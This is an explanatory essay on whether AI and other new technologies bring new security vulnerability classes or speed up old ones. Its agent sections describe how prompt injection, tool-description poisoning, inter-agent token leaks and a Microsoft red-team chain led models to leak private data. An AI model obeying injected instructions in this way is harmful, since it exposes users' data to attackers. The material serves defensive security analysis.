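# Whether New Technologies Create New Classes of Security Vulnerability or Accelerate Old Ones

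## Vulnerabilities, vulnerability classes and security controls

Computer security protects authorised people's access to computers and the information in them, and keeps everyone else out. As computing has spread from shared mainframes to the web, rented data centres, phones and artificial intelligence (AI), specialists have disagreed at each step about how much of the old knowledge still applies. Some hold that the new technology brings flaws that existing remedies cannot fix, while others hold that it brings the old flaws faster and in greater numbers.

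Two people can agree on every fact about a new technology and still disagree about whether it has brought new vulnerabilities, because they may define the word differently. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen definitions, from a mistake in a program to "the inability to withstand adversity". This section defines its terms using the example of a small web shop, where customers log in with a password and a database holds their names, addresses and orders.

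A **security requirement** is something the shop must guarantee, such as that only Tom and the staff who pack his parcel can read his address. A **control** is a measure that prevents, limits or detects attacks, such as the password check or a log of who opened which record. A **vulnerability** is a flaw in this shop that an attacker can use to break a requirement, such as a badly written line of code behind the login page. A **vulnerability class** is a group of vulnerabilities that share a cause and, usually, a remedy. Thousands of other shops may contain the same kind of bad line. An **attack** is the act of using a vulnerability.

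Requirements and controls are easy to confuse because people often state a requirement in terms of a control ("customers must have a password"). But the shop could replace passwords with fingerprint readers and the requirement would stay the same. A control can also fail while the requirement stays the same. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial that security specialists still cite, Saltzer and Schroeder calculated that there are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. That might be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through all of them in under half a second.

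Most requirements fall under three headings. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, and the shop would lose it if its address list leaked. Integrity means that only authorised people can change the information, and the shop would lose it if a stranger altered a price. Availability means that authorised people can use the system when they need it, and the shop would lose it if the site went down on the busiest day of the year. Saltzer and Schroeder used the same three categories, and their examples of lost availability included physical damage to the computer from a bullet.

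They also called security a negative requirement. To prove that a system prevents all unauthorised use, its designers would have to anticipate every possible threat. So a shop can withstand every attack its owners know of and still be compromised by one that nobody has thought of yet. This is why a new technology worries people even when the security requirements have not changed.

### SQL injection and parameterised queries

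Programs usually talk to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the shop's code looks up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a ready-made command:

```
SELECT name, address FROM customers WHERE user_name = '[typed text]'
```

A visitor who types `tom` gets Tom's record. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, has an attacker type `tom' or '1'='1` instead. The command that reaches the database is now this:

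```
SELECT name, address FROM customers WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after `tom` closes the name early, and everything after it becomes part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the database returns the name and address of every customer. Other input can change or delete records, so the same flaw also threatens integrity and availability.

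OWASP strongly discourages relying on input filters, which remove quotation marks or mark them as harmless, as a defence against SQL injection. A filter's author has to think of every dangerous input in advance. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, describes such filters as brittle, hard to enforce at scale and frequently bypassed by attackers.

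A parameterised query works differently. The developer writes the command with a gap in it:

```
SELECT name, address FROM customers WHERE user_name = ?
```

The developer defines the whole command first, and the program passes the typed text separately, as a value for the gap. If the attacker tries the same trick, the database searches for a customer whose user name is exactly `tom' or '1'='1` and finds none. Rewording the attack does not help, because no text in the gap can become part of the command. This one practice therefore prevents every vulnerability with this cause, including those that nobody has found.

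The placeholder in a parameterized query can hold a value, but not a table name, a column name or a sort direction. For these, OWASP recommends that the developer list the permitted choices and let the user's input select among them. Omitting this step can leave the query open to injection. A February 2026 record in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, describes a critical SQL injection flaw in the sort-order clause of FacturaScripts, an open-source accounting package.

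### What CVE and CWE record

The FacturaScripts flaw has the identifier CVE-2026-25513. CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the public list that gives each known vulnerability in a product its own record. According to NIST, the list dates from 1999; the American non-profit MITRE maintains it with US government sponsorship, and software vendors and researchers around the world assign many of the identifiers.

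MITRE also runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of weakness in which SQL injection is CWE-89. MITRE's *New to CWE* explains that an entry describes the mistake, its usual consequences and ways to prevent it, and cites CVE records as real examples. GCVE lists 28,615 vulnerability records that refer to CWE-89. A CVE record documents where a problem appeared, and the CWE entry helps explain what allowed it. CISA and the FBI want manufacturers to attach an accurate CWE number to every CVE record, so that the industry can track whole classes of defect and customers can see which ones a vendor keeps producing.

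The two lists can change independently. The CVE list grew by about 47,800 records in 2025 and by 106,057 in the first eleven months of 2026, according to *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a running count by the AI research group Epoch AI. MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0*, the current catalogue, has 956 weaknesses. An increase in CVE records is not evidence of a new class, because every new record may belong to a type that specialists described twenty years ago. The count also does not track the number of existing flaws, because Epoch AI dates each record by its publication and reporting habits differ. For example, after the Linux project gained the right to issue its own CVE numbers in February 2024, it assigned them to thousands of bug fixes.

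A known remedy does not make a class disappear, either. The widely used database MySQL introduced prepared statements, the mechanism behind parameterised queries, in 2004. SQL injection still ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. The month that list appeared, David C called SQL injection rare in today's websites, writing in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Both can be true because MITRE's ranking draws on CVE records for software products, including those with few users, and does not measure how many live websites are open to the attack. Some developers still fail to apply the remedy. The CISA and FBI alert followed a campaign in which attackers used SQL injection in a single file-transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations.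 In September 2026, CISA was still pressing software makers to eliminate recurring weaknesses at the source, as Zorz reported in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026).

### The confused deputy

Some flaws involve no malformed input. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) described one at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file called STAT in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The directory also held BILL, the company's billing records.

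Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. Because the compiler made the request to open the file, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the debugging output overwrite the billing information.

Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and Tymshare. The compiler could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. This ambiguity explains the term "confused deputy", which means a privileged program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Checking for the name BILL would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and would gain more. Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some programs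 soon turned out to need more than two.

Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold its own token for STAT, but it would write the debugging output with a token supplied by the customer. A customer without access to BILL could not supply a token for it.

The web shop is a deputy too. Its software can read every order in the database, whoever the visitor is. Say Tom's order page has an address ending in 1041 and he changes that to 1042. If the software checks only that he has logged in, it displays a stranger's order. A parameterised query would not prevent this, because 1042 is an ordinary value and the command runs exactly as written. The cause differs from that of SQL injection, and so must the remedy, so it makes sense to treat the two as separate classes even though the victim loses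 the same data.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and related principles

Tom's order page lacks something Saltzer and Schroeder asked for in 1975. They argued that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, but that experience could make flaws fewer and less serious, so they offered eight design principles. Two of these principles matter most for what follows.

**Least privilege** means giving every program and user only the privileges their job requires. OWASP uses the example of a login page, which needs to read the username and password fields but never write to them. A sign-up page does need to add rows, so the two pages should use different database accounts. If the login page has an SQL injection flaw, this separation doesn't remove the flaw but does limit the damage, because the attacker can read only what that account can read and cannot change a price or delete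 an order.

**Complete mediation** requires a system to check authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The order page must check each time that the order belongs to the visitor, even if the visitor has already logged in. If the system stores the results of earlier checks to save time, it must update them when someone's rights change. Otherwise, a clerk dismissed at noon can keep reading orders until he logs out.

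The other six are shorter to state:

- *Fail-safe defaults*: refuse access unless a rule grants it.
- *Separation of privilege*: where feasible, require two keys, which different people or programs can hold.
- *Economy of mechanism*: keep the protective parts small enough to inspect line by line.
- *Open design*: rely on secret keys or passwords, never on attackers' ignorance of how the system works.
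- *Least common mechanism*: minimise the machinery that all users share, since it can leak information between them.
- *Psychological acceptability*: make protection easy enough that people apply it correctly out of habit.

Saltzer and Schroeder regarded these principles as warnings more than absolute rules. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". MITRE's 2025 ranking fits that judgement. Missing authorisation, the absence of a check, rose from ninth to fourth, and the order-number trick, which has its own CWE entry, rose from thirtieth to twenty-fourth.

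### Language models and agents

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short piece of text. It starts from a prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and the material to work on, such as a customer's email. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is, the surrounding software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. An AI agent adds tools to this loop, such as a database search or a refund function, which are described in the prompt. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. A shop's agent could read a complaint, look up the order and refund the customer this way. The model receives the instructions and the customer's email as a single sequence of tokens,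 and David C stresses that current models enforce no security boundary between them. Prompt injection is the attack that exploits this missing boundary.

### What a new technology might change

People disagree about how much of the older knowledge applies to such a system. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for CISA, Lai and Spring treat AI as another type of software and want its developers to start with existing security practices. They accept that some problems specific to AI will remain. They consider inputs that an attacker crafts to make a model misclassify an image "practically different" from ordinary failures to check input, even if the concept is similar.

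The same question arises for the cloud and for phones. A new technology may change what a system has to guarantee. It may leave those requirements unchanged but make familiar controls ineffective, or introduce a kind of flaw that no existing remedy removes. Or it may change only how many flaws there are and how quickly attackers find and use them.

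## Three views of what new technology does to security

Most specialists who write about AI and security lean towards one of three positions. The **continuity view** is that new technology changes the speed and scale of attacks but not the basic requirements or the kinds of flaw. The **new-class view** is that some technologies bring flaws that existing remedies cannot fix. The **speed view** is that a large enough change in pace makes existing controls inadequate even if every flaw is of an old kind. Few people hold any of these views without qualification, and opponents sometimes cite the same document.

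### The continuity view

Lai and Spring, writing for CISA in 2023, complained that discussions of AI "swirl with mysticism". They want AI treated like other software, so its flaws should get CVE identifiers and its developers should publish a software bill of materials, an inventory of components, that covers the models and their data. Developers should also handle model files with care, because some file formats can carry code that runs when someone loads them, and programmers have long known not to run code from untrusted sources.

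Their best argument is that an attacker doesn't have to fool the model. Suppose a burglar wants a shop's camera software to miss him. He could wear a pattern designed to make the model misclassify the image, or he could break into the server through a known flaw that the shop never patched and change the model's output. Both give him the same result, and attackers already have well-practised methods for breaking into servers. Lai and Spring conclude that problems specific to AI matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure. They add that AI projects already carry too much technical debt, the future work created by shortcuts taken now, because their developers have skipped standard practices.

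This is a sound argument about which work to do first. But the two routes are still different flaws, since patching the server leaves the patterned coat as effective as before. The argument is also somewhat weaker when the model is the easiest part of the system to reach. An attacker can reach a shop's email agent by sending it an email, without breaking into anything. Lai and Spring took their examples from image classifiers, which usually give an attacker less to gain than an agent that can issue refunds.

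Ed Williams argues for the continuity view in a 2026 TechRadar article, *Why AI is accelerating old cyber risks, not creating new ones*. He heads penetration testing (attacking clients' systems with permission to find their weaknesses) at LevelBlue, which sells security services. He lists flaws that organisations already had five or ten years ago: unpatched systems, weak identity controls, excessive privileges and insecure connections to third parties. AI helps attackers find and exploit these faster and with less skill. He counts even a recent attack that ran without human supervision as an acceleration of existing methods.

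Williams worries about distraction. Boards ask about AI risk and security teams look for "AI-specific" products, while the company still has no complete list of its own machines. An attacker will probably come in through a machine missing from that list. This practical point would hold even if AI had also brought some new flaws. Williams opens, however, by calling AI a source of "entirely new categories of threat", which is hard to reconcile with his title.

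He treats prompt injection as an extension of familiar concerns such as input validation, the practice of checking input before a program acts on it. This comparison classifies the problem but does not provide a fix. Parameterised queries were a much stronger remedy for SQL injection than checking the input.

Goldfarb (2026), in *AI Has Changed Attack Speed, Not Security Fundamentals*, applies similar reasoning to virtual patching. A virtual patch is a rule placed in front of a vulnerable program, often in a firewall, that blocks attempts to exploit a flaw until the program itself is fixed. Goldfarb argues that even though AI speeds up the discovery and exploitation of flaws, virtual patching is still a matter of strong application security and defence in depth, which is the use of several layers of control so that an attacker who gets past one meets another.

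### Old flaws in OWASP's list for AI agents

In December 2025, OWASP released a list of the ten main risks in AI agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, using the language of the new-class view: "Once AI began taking actions, the nature of security changed forever." They tied most of the entries to a real incident or a demonstrated attack. The example for the first entry, Agent Goal Hijack, is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts turned an AI assistant into a tool for stealing data.

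Yet several entries describe flaws with long histories. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication covers agents that exchange messages without encrypting them or checking who sent them, a problem engineers have dealt with for as long as computers have exchanged messages. The third entry, Identity and Privilege Abuse, contains two older flaws, one of which is Hardy's confused deputy.

Sotiropoulos, the list's co-lead, gives an example in *Agentic Security* (2026), a set of slides hosted by NIST. A coding assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, a service that stores software projects, so it can manage the projects' settings. When the assistant hands a task to another agent with fewer privileges, the token leaks to that agent. An attacker then sends the second agent a crafted request, and it uses the inherited token to make a private project public or delete it. Sotiropoulos calls this second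 agent a confused deputy.

This case is similar to that of Tymshare's compiler, but not identical. The compiler needed its access to the system directory and used it for the wrong person, whereas the second agent should never have held the GitHub token. Hardy's remedy was a token that grants access to one file, but in this case an overly broad token is part of the cause. Sotiropoulos recommends applying least privilege to agents by using tokens that work only within a single workflow. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a summary of the entry by a company that sells agent security, describes a case closer to Hardy's, in which an agent with few privileges passes valid-looking instructions to an agent with many, which carries them out.

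PointGuard AI also lists the time-of-check to time-of-use race, in which a program checks that something is safe or permitted, the situation changes, and the program acts on the outdated answer. For example, a shop's agent might confirm at nine o'clock that a clerk may issue refunds. The shop dismisses the clerk at ten, but the agent is working through a long queue and still pays out a refund on the clerk's authority at noon. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation already covers this case, and PointGuard AI's advice to authorise each action separately follows it closely.

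*Mind the Gap* (2025), the first study of races between check and use in agents built on language models, adapted detection and prevention techniques from systems security. It assembled 66 realistic user tasks in which an agent checks a file or a response from another service, and an attacker can change it before the agent uses it. Automated detection reached an accuracy of at most 25 percent. One likely reason is that an agent chooses its steps as it runs, while in an ordinary program the check and the use sit at fixed places in the code, where a developer or a tool can find them. The paper also applies an old idea that still makes sense for agents, which is to join the two steps into a single tool call so that an attacker has less chance to act between them.

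*Old Bugs, New Brains* (Finch, 2026) extends the comparison to four pairs. Finch, who works for Packetlabs, which sells penetration testing, argues that AI agents have brought back old vulnerability classes without creating new ones. One of his older examples is stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker leaves a script in a place such as a product review, and the website delivers it to later visitors, whose browsers run it. Another is "living off the land", in which an attacker uses only legitimate programs already on the victim's computer.

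| Older flaw or technique | Counterpart in AI agents | What Finch counts as new |
|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | Text planted in an agent's long-term memory | A later conversation triggers it |
| Confused deputy | A low-privilege agent instructs a high-privilege one | There are many deputies, and they act at different times |
| Race between check and use | Permissions change during an agent's workflow | The workflow may run for hours after the check |
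| Living off the land | A chain of permitted tool calls with a forbidden result | The steps are spread over several agents and are hard to trace |

Finch credits the first three pairs to OWASP, and the fourth is his own extrapolation. More importantly, he concedes that these old flaws now sit in systems that existing security controls are not equipped to handle. If he is right on both points, the flaws are old but the remedies may not work, which is close to what defenders of the new-class view want to establish.

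### The new-class view

One view is that language models create a new class of vulnerability. SQL injection can be fixed with parameterised queries because the database language separates commands from values, but a language model has no such boundary, as David C stressed.

Ordinary software also behaves repeatably. An input that exposed the customer table once will expose it again, and a developer can rerun that input after the repair to check that it fails. But the software around a language model usually picks each token partly at random. An email that triggers an improper refund on the third attempt may have failed on the first two, so a tester learns little from one failed attempt.

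The shop's flaw is in a line of code that someone can find and replace, but a large model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that its developer adjusts together during training. If the model follows an instruction hidden in a stranger's email, there is no faulty line to correct. The developer can make the failure rarer with further training, but has no equivalent of the parameterised query.

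Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, turn this intuition into a theory of testing. They work at Tencent's Zhuque Lab and built AI-Infra-Guard, a free tool that looks for weaknesses in AI systems. AI systems, they write, "differ fundamentally" from traditional software, because a deployed AI application combines servers, outside tools, installed add-ons, an agent's behaviour and a language model. They argue that each layer has its own kind of flaw, and that a tester needs a different kind of evidence to establish each one:

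- **Signature evidence** is a known pattern that a tester can observe from outside, such as the version number of a server with a published flaw.
- **Semantic evidence** comes from working out what code or text means, as when an auditor finds an instruction hidden in the description of a tool.
- **Behavioural evidence** appears only when someone interacts with the running system, for instance by getting an agent to disclose its developer's instructions.
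- **Statistical evidence** requires many trials. Yang and colleagues' main example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse.

From this they derive the rule that a test is valid only if it can produce the kind of evidence the flaw requires. A scanner that matches version numbers cannot measure how often jailbreaks succeed against a model. They conclude that no scanner built on a single method can cover an entire modern AI system.

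The rule helps testers, but it is less useful for deciding whether the flaws are new. Yang and colleagues place confused-deputy attacks under behavioural evidence, yet Hardy described one in 1988. A tester who changes an order number from 1041 to 1042 in an ordinary web shop is also gathering behavioural evidence. Repeated trials aren't new either, because a race between check and use may succeed only when the timing is right. However, a developer can use repeated trials of a race to find a fault and remove it, whereas repeated trials of a jailbreak produce a success rate that further training may lower without bringing it to zero.

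Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the risks in the software around AI models are "mundane in mechanism", such as a model server that anyone on the internet can use without a password. Of their tool's 1,443 vulnerability rules for 75 AI products, 1,356 compare version numbers, as conventional scanners do. Those scanners miss AI products partly because their databases lack entries for such recent software. They also handle irregular version numbers poorly. For example, llama.cpp, a program for running language models, labels its releases with build numbers such as b7824. Scanner makers can fix both problems with more data and better code.

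Their strongest candidate for a new flaw involves the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Each tool comes with a plain-language description, which the model receives as trusted text. Suppose the web shop's agent uses an outside parcel-tracking tool whose description requires every request to include the customer's full order history. The agent could start sending private data to the tool's owner, even though the tool's code may contain no errors. Yang and colleagues call this tool poisoning and place it in an attack class "with no analogue in traditional software".

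The claim that this class of vulnerability has "no analogue" goes too far. The class includes the "rug pull", in which a tool's provider changes the description after the user has approved it. That is a race between check and use, and a record of the approved text would reveal the change. Malicious components from outside suppliers are familiar too. Only the mechanism, in which a sentence of documentation changes what the software does, lacks a good precedent. A developer can read a suspicious description and reject it, but cannot make the model treat every description purely as information.

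### The speed view

The speed view holds that some controls work only while defenders act faster than attackers, so attackers who become fast enough can defeat them even if every vulnerability is of a known kind. Patching is the main example. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong, and customers are safe only if they install it before an attack arrives. Companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). In Coker's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026), Dick O'Brien of Symantec, which sells security products, concludes that organisations must move beyond patching and adopt an "assume exploit" mindset. That means designing a system on the expectation that attackers will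 exploit some flaw before it is patched, and limiting what they can do next.

### Microsoft's mixed position

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that language models amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones. This is the seventh of eight lessons they drew from the work of Microsoft's AI red team. A red team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

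One of their case studies involved an old kind of vulnerability. The team tested an AI service for processing video and found that it used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common open-source video program. By uploading a specially made video file, an attacker could get the service to send requests to machines on its internal network, which outsiders could not reach directly. This flaw is called server-side request forgery and has its own CWE number. The product team updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network, which are standard remedies that did not involve the AI model.

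Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe an attack, discovered by other researchers, on encrypted conversations with GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. The services sent their answers token by token, and encryption hid the words but not the length of each token. An eavesdropper could reconstruct much of the text from those lengths. The fix was to change how the services transmitted data. Leaks through size or timing are an old problem, but the way a language model produces text had created a new way for one to occur.

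Their first examples of new risks come from the model itself. Many AI products retrieve documents and add them to the model's prompt, and an attacker can hide instructions in such a document. The red team used this form of prompt injection in several operations to change a model's behaviour and to extract private data. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend cleaning the input and training models to give some instructions priority over others, but expect these measures only to reduce the risk. They say a developer must assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that if the input includes private information, the output may reveal it.

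In tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following a user's instructions, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to jailbreak. A large model may also respond to a harmful request written in an encoding that a smaller one cannot decode. Parameterised queries involved no such trade-off, because a database loses no useful function when it stops treating a customer's name as a command.

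Attacks often combine the two kinds of risk. In one operation, the team used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions. They then used a hidden instruction to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran it to extract private user data. Prompt injection started the attack, but the theft also depended on a system that would run the generated code with access to users' data. Least privilege could have limited the damage without changing the model.

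Bullwinkel and colleagues support their position with broad experience and a handful of case studies. Their paper shows that both old and new flaws exist in real products, but it does not report how many of their findings were of each kind. They say that attackers usually choose simple methods, and that attacks on the whole system often work better than attacks on the model alone. This supports Lai and Spring's view of where to begin, though the two groups disagree about how much will remain afterwards.

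### Where the views part

Some of the dispute is about what counts as a class. For example, an attacker can plant text in an agent's memory to influence later conversations. Finch groups attacks by their pattern, so he classes this as stored cross-site scripting. Yang and colleagues group flaws by the evidence a tester needs, which would put the two in different classes. Grouping by cause and remedy also separates them, because a website can stop cross-site scripting by encoding user-submitted text so that the browser displays it instead of running it, and no known encoding does the same for a language model. Finch's grouping helps testers think of attacks to try, but grouping by remedy is more useful to developers, who need to know whether an existing fix will work.

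That leads to the factual question of how far the old remedies carry over. They carried over completely for the outdated copy of FFmpeg. Narrower permissions limit the harm from the leaked GitHub token, although an attacker who manipulates the agent can still misuse whatever permissions remain. For races between check and use, joining the two steps helps, but automated detection has so far done poorly. The older principles limit the consequences of prompt injection but don't remove its cause. People on either side could accept all four judgements and still disagree about which to emphasise.

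People also draw different lessons from history. Williams looks back over a decade and finds the same basics neglected. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, often giving an attacker control. They predict that layers of defence and better design will likewise largely contain prompt injection without eliminating it. But developers can prevent most buffer overflows by using memory-safe languages, which Lai and Spring already recommend for the code that handles model files. Prompt injection has no such remedy yet, so the comparison only weakly supports the prediction. The cloud and the smartphone offer a fairer test, since specialists can now compare what people expected of them with what happened.

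Williams and O'Brien agree on the facts about pace but disagree about the response. Williams wants organisations to do the established work with more discipline, while O'Brien wants them to stop relying on patches arriving in time. Faster computers made the four-letter password useless even though nobody had discovered a new flaw, which shows that O'Brien's kind of argument can be right. Patching is harder to judge because AI can also help defenders find, test and install fixes, so the outcome depends on which side gains more speed.

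## How to tell a new vulnerability class from an old one

David C points out that SQL injection, cross-site scripting and buffer overflows all come from the same mistake, in which a system executes something it should have handled only as data. Prompt injection also fits this description, so at this level of generality AI has not created a new class of vulnerability.

At the opposite extreme, every flaw is new. No program except FacturaScripts has that exact mistake in that exact sort-order clause.

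"Data treated as instructions" is too broad a description to help a developer choose between parameterising a query, encoding text for the browser and changing programming language. A description of one line in FacturaScripts is too narrow to help her find flaws anywhere else. A useful class lies between the two, and researchers have been looking for the right level of generality since the 1970s.

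### From RISOS to CWE

Early security analysts searched operating systems for flaws and patched what they found. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) recalled in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* that more flaws always seemed to appear. Two American projects therefore began to study which kinds of flaw recur.

One was RISOS (Research in Secured Operating Systems), at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory. Its final report, *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin and colleagues, 1976), describes a program that starts reading from a tape and ends before the read has finished. The operating system never releases the program's memory, so no other program can use it until someone restarts the machine. Because the same trick worked on different manufacturers' computers, Abbott and colleagues suspected that errors came in generic classes,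 and they proposed seven. One of these, "asynchronous validation", includes the race between check and use that PointGuard AI now lists among the risks of AI agents.

The Protection Analysis project, at the University of Southern California, aimed to let people without security expertise find flaws. In *Pattern-Directed Protection Evaluation*, Carlstedt, Bisbey and Popek (1975) described a system routine that loaded one of its own parts by name. A user who gave his program the same name could get it to run with the system's full privileges. They reduced this flaw to a pattern in which one routine gets a component from another by name, the component needs to be genuine, and neither routine checks that it is. An evaluator could then look for the same pattern in other operating systems.

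Carlstedt and colleagues also noted that broader patterns were less immediately useful in a search, because the evaluator first had to work out what each abstract term meant in the system at hand. They believed that there were fewer than 25 basic types of error, whereas CWE now lists 956 weaknesses. Some of that growth reflects fifty years of new software, but much of it is probably because CWE includes narrow types as well as broad ones.

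The final report of the Protection Analysis project (Bisbey and Hollingworth, 1978) lists automated detection among the project's aims. According to Landwehr and colleagues, the project recorded more than 100 errors from six operating systems and sorted them into ten categories, later reduced to four, but the search technique proved hard to automate.

Landwehr and colleagues wanted instead to help people decide where to focus their effort. They classified 50 documented flaws by how and when each one entered the system and where it was located. More testing and code review should help if most flaws are accidents, but vetting programmers would do more if they plant the flaws deliberately. They traced 22 of the flaws to the requirements, specification or design stage, but warned that their sample was not representative.

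"A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws" argues that a taxonomy is never neutral, because choosing what to record and which differences matter amounts to a theory of the subject. Its scheme has a catch-all category for "other exploitable logic errors". A taxonomy with such a category has a place for any future flaw, so fitting a flaw into an existing taxonomy does not prove that the flaw is old.

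CWE began with a more commercial need. *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration* proposed extending the idea of the CVE list to tools and services that check code for security flaws. Another early paper, *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, complained that the existing taxonomies were out of date and did not adequately represent the flaws in modern software. CWE deals with the problem of level by having four of them, which MITRE's *CWE Glossary* and its catalogue pages define:

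| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | A mistake in its most abstract form | Incorrect calculation |
| Class | A mistake usually independent of any language or technology | Uncontrolled resource consumption |
| Base | A mistake in enough detail to suggest how to detect and prevent it | Use of an externally controlled format string |
| Variant | A mistake tied to a certain type of product | An incomplete validation method in Struts, a framework for web applications |

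*CWE Relationships*, Risk Based Prioritization's guide for security teams, advises against assigning real vulnerabilities to CWE's pillars because they are too general. CWE also has a level called "class", but a vulnerability class in the ordinary sense corresponds most closely to the level below it, called "base".

### Four tests

The obvious test is whether the cause is different, but it works only when both sides have agreed on how abstractly to describe causes. Cause is useful to compare because a developer who understands the mistake usually knows where to look for the fix. However, anyone can merge two causes by describing them more abstractly, or separate them by adding detail. Landwehr and colleagues also observed that security breaches, like accidents, typically have several causes, so an analyst has to choose which one to classify by.

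A **broken assumption** is a more dramatic sign of novelty. If designers everywhere relied on something that turns out to be false, every defence built on it becomes doubtful at once. But ordinary flaws break assumptions too. Landwehr and colleagues give the example of a race between check and use, where the programmer assumed that nothing could change in between. The test should therefore count only assumptions that competent designers shared and that other defences depended on. Even then it can mislead. The four-letter password rested on such an assumption, and when the assumption failed, the password became obsolete as a control, but no new class of flaw was created.

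For developers, the most useful test is whether a known remedy also works against the new vulnerability. They can check by applying the remedy properly and trying the attack again. The test also limits the argument over how broadly to describe a class, because a description that covers flaws with different remedies is too broad to guide a repair. The answer still depends on which older vulnerability is used for comparison. Prompt injection looks newer when compared with SQL injection than when compared with the confused deputy.

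A remedy can also fail for reasons unrelated to the flaw, and such a failure doesn't show whether the flaw is new. Landwehr and colleagues mention an early operating system that ran code from users' memory with full system privileges. By the time anyone recognised the danger, removing the flaw would have made the system incompatible with other software, so the flaw remained.

The remaining test is whether **known detection methods** fail. Failure matters to anyone who relies on a clean scan or a code review, but it is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence for a new class, because it may mean only that nobody knew what to look for. Carlstedt and colleagues reported an error just three instructions away from one that someone had already corrected, and found that people with no experience of such work could find errors once they had a specific pattern. Detection can also fail for old flaws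 in new settings, as it did for races between check and use in AI agents.

### Format string bugs

Programs in the language C often print text with a function called `printf`. Its first argument is a template, or format string, in which markers stand for values:

```
printf("Hello, %s", name);
```

A developer who wants to print only the name might write `printf(name)`. This works for a name like "Tom". But `printf` uses the name as the template, so if a visitor types `%x %x %x`, it prints three values the developer never supplied. The function has no realistic way to tell how many values it received, so it takes whatever comes next in the program's memory. The marker `%n` is more dangerous because it makes `printf` write to memory, which a skilled attacker can use to take control of the program.

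MITRE's *CWE-134*, the catalogue entry for format string bugs, dates the class to about 1999 and cites a description by Tim Newsham from September 2000. C was more than 25 years old by then, so the flaw had long been possible in a technology that programmers thought they knew well.

A format string bug can occur without a buffer overflow, although people often group the two together and their consequences can be similar. In one of MITRE's examples, the developer copies a visitor's input into a 128-byte buffer with a function that writes at most 128 bytes. This guards against an overflow, but the program also uses the input as the format string, so an attacker can still read and write memory. The two bugs therefore have different causes, and limiting the length of the write fixes only the overflow.

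The comparison with SQL injection is less clear. The repair is to write `printf("%s", name)`, which resembles a parameterised query because the developer keeps the template constant and passes the visitor's text as a value. A defender of the continuity view could fairly argue that both repairs use the same idea. But parameterising every query in the shop does not repair any of its calls to `printf`.

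MITRE's classification reflects this ambiguity by putting format string bugs under "Exposure of Resource to Wrong Sphere" in its view for researchers and under "Improper Input Validation" in another view. *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (1996) instead took biology as its model, where each species has exactly one place.

The other two tests give weaker results. Programmers had assumed that printing text was harmless, but few other defences depended on that assumption. Testing from outside often misses the bugs because many are in error messages that programs rarely print. Manual review and automated tools find them easily in source code, which is why MITRE considers them rare. They still occur, and GCVE has a February 2025 record of one in FortiOS, the operating system of Fortinet's widely used firewalls. So a class can be new without being hard to find or fix.

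### Spectre and Meltdown

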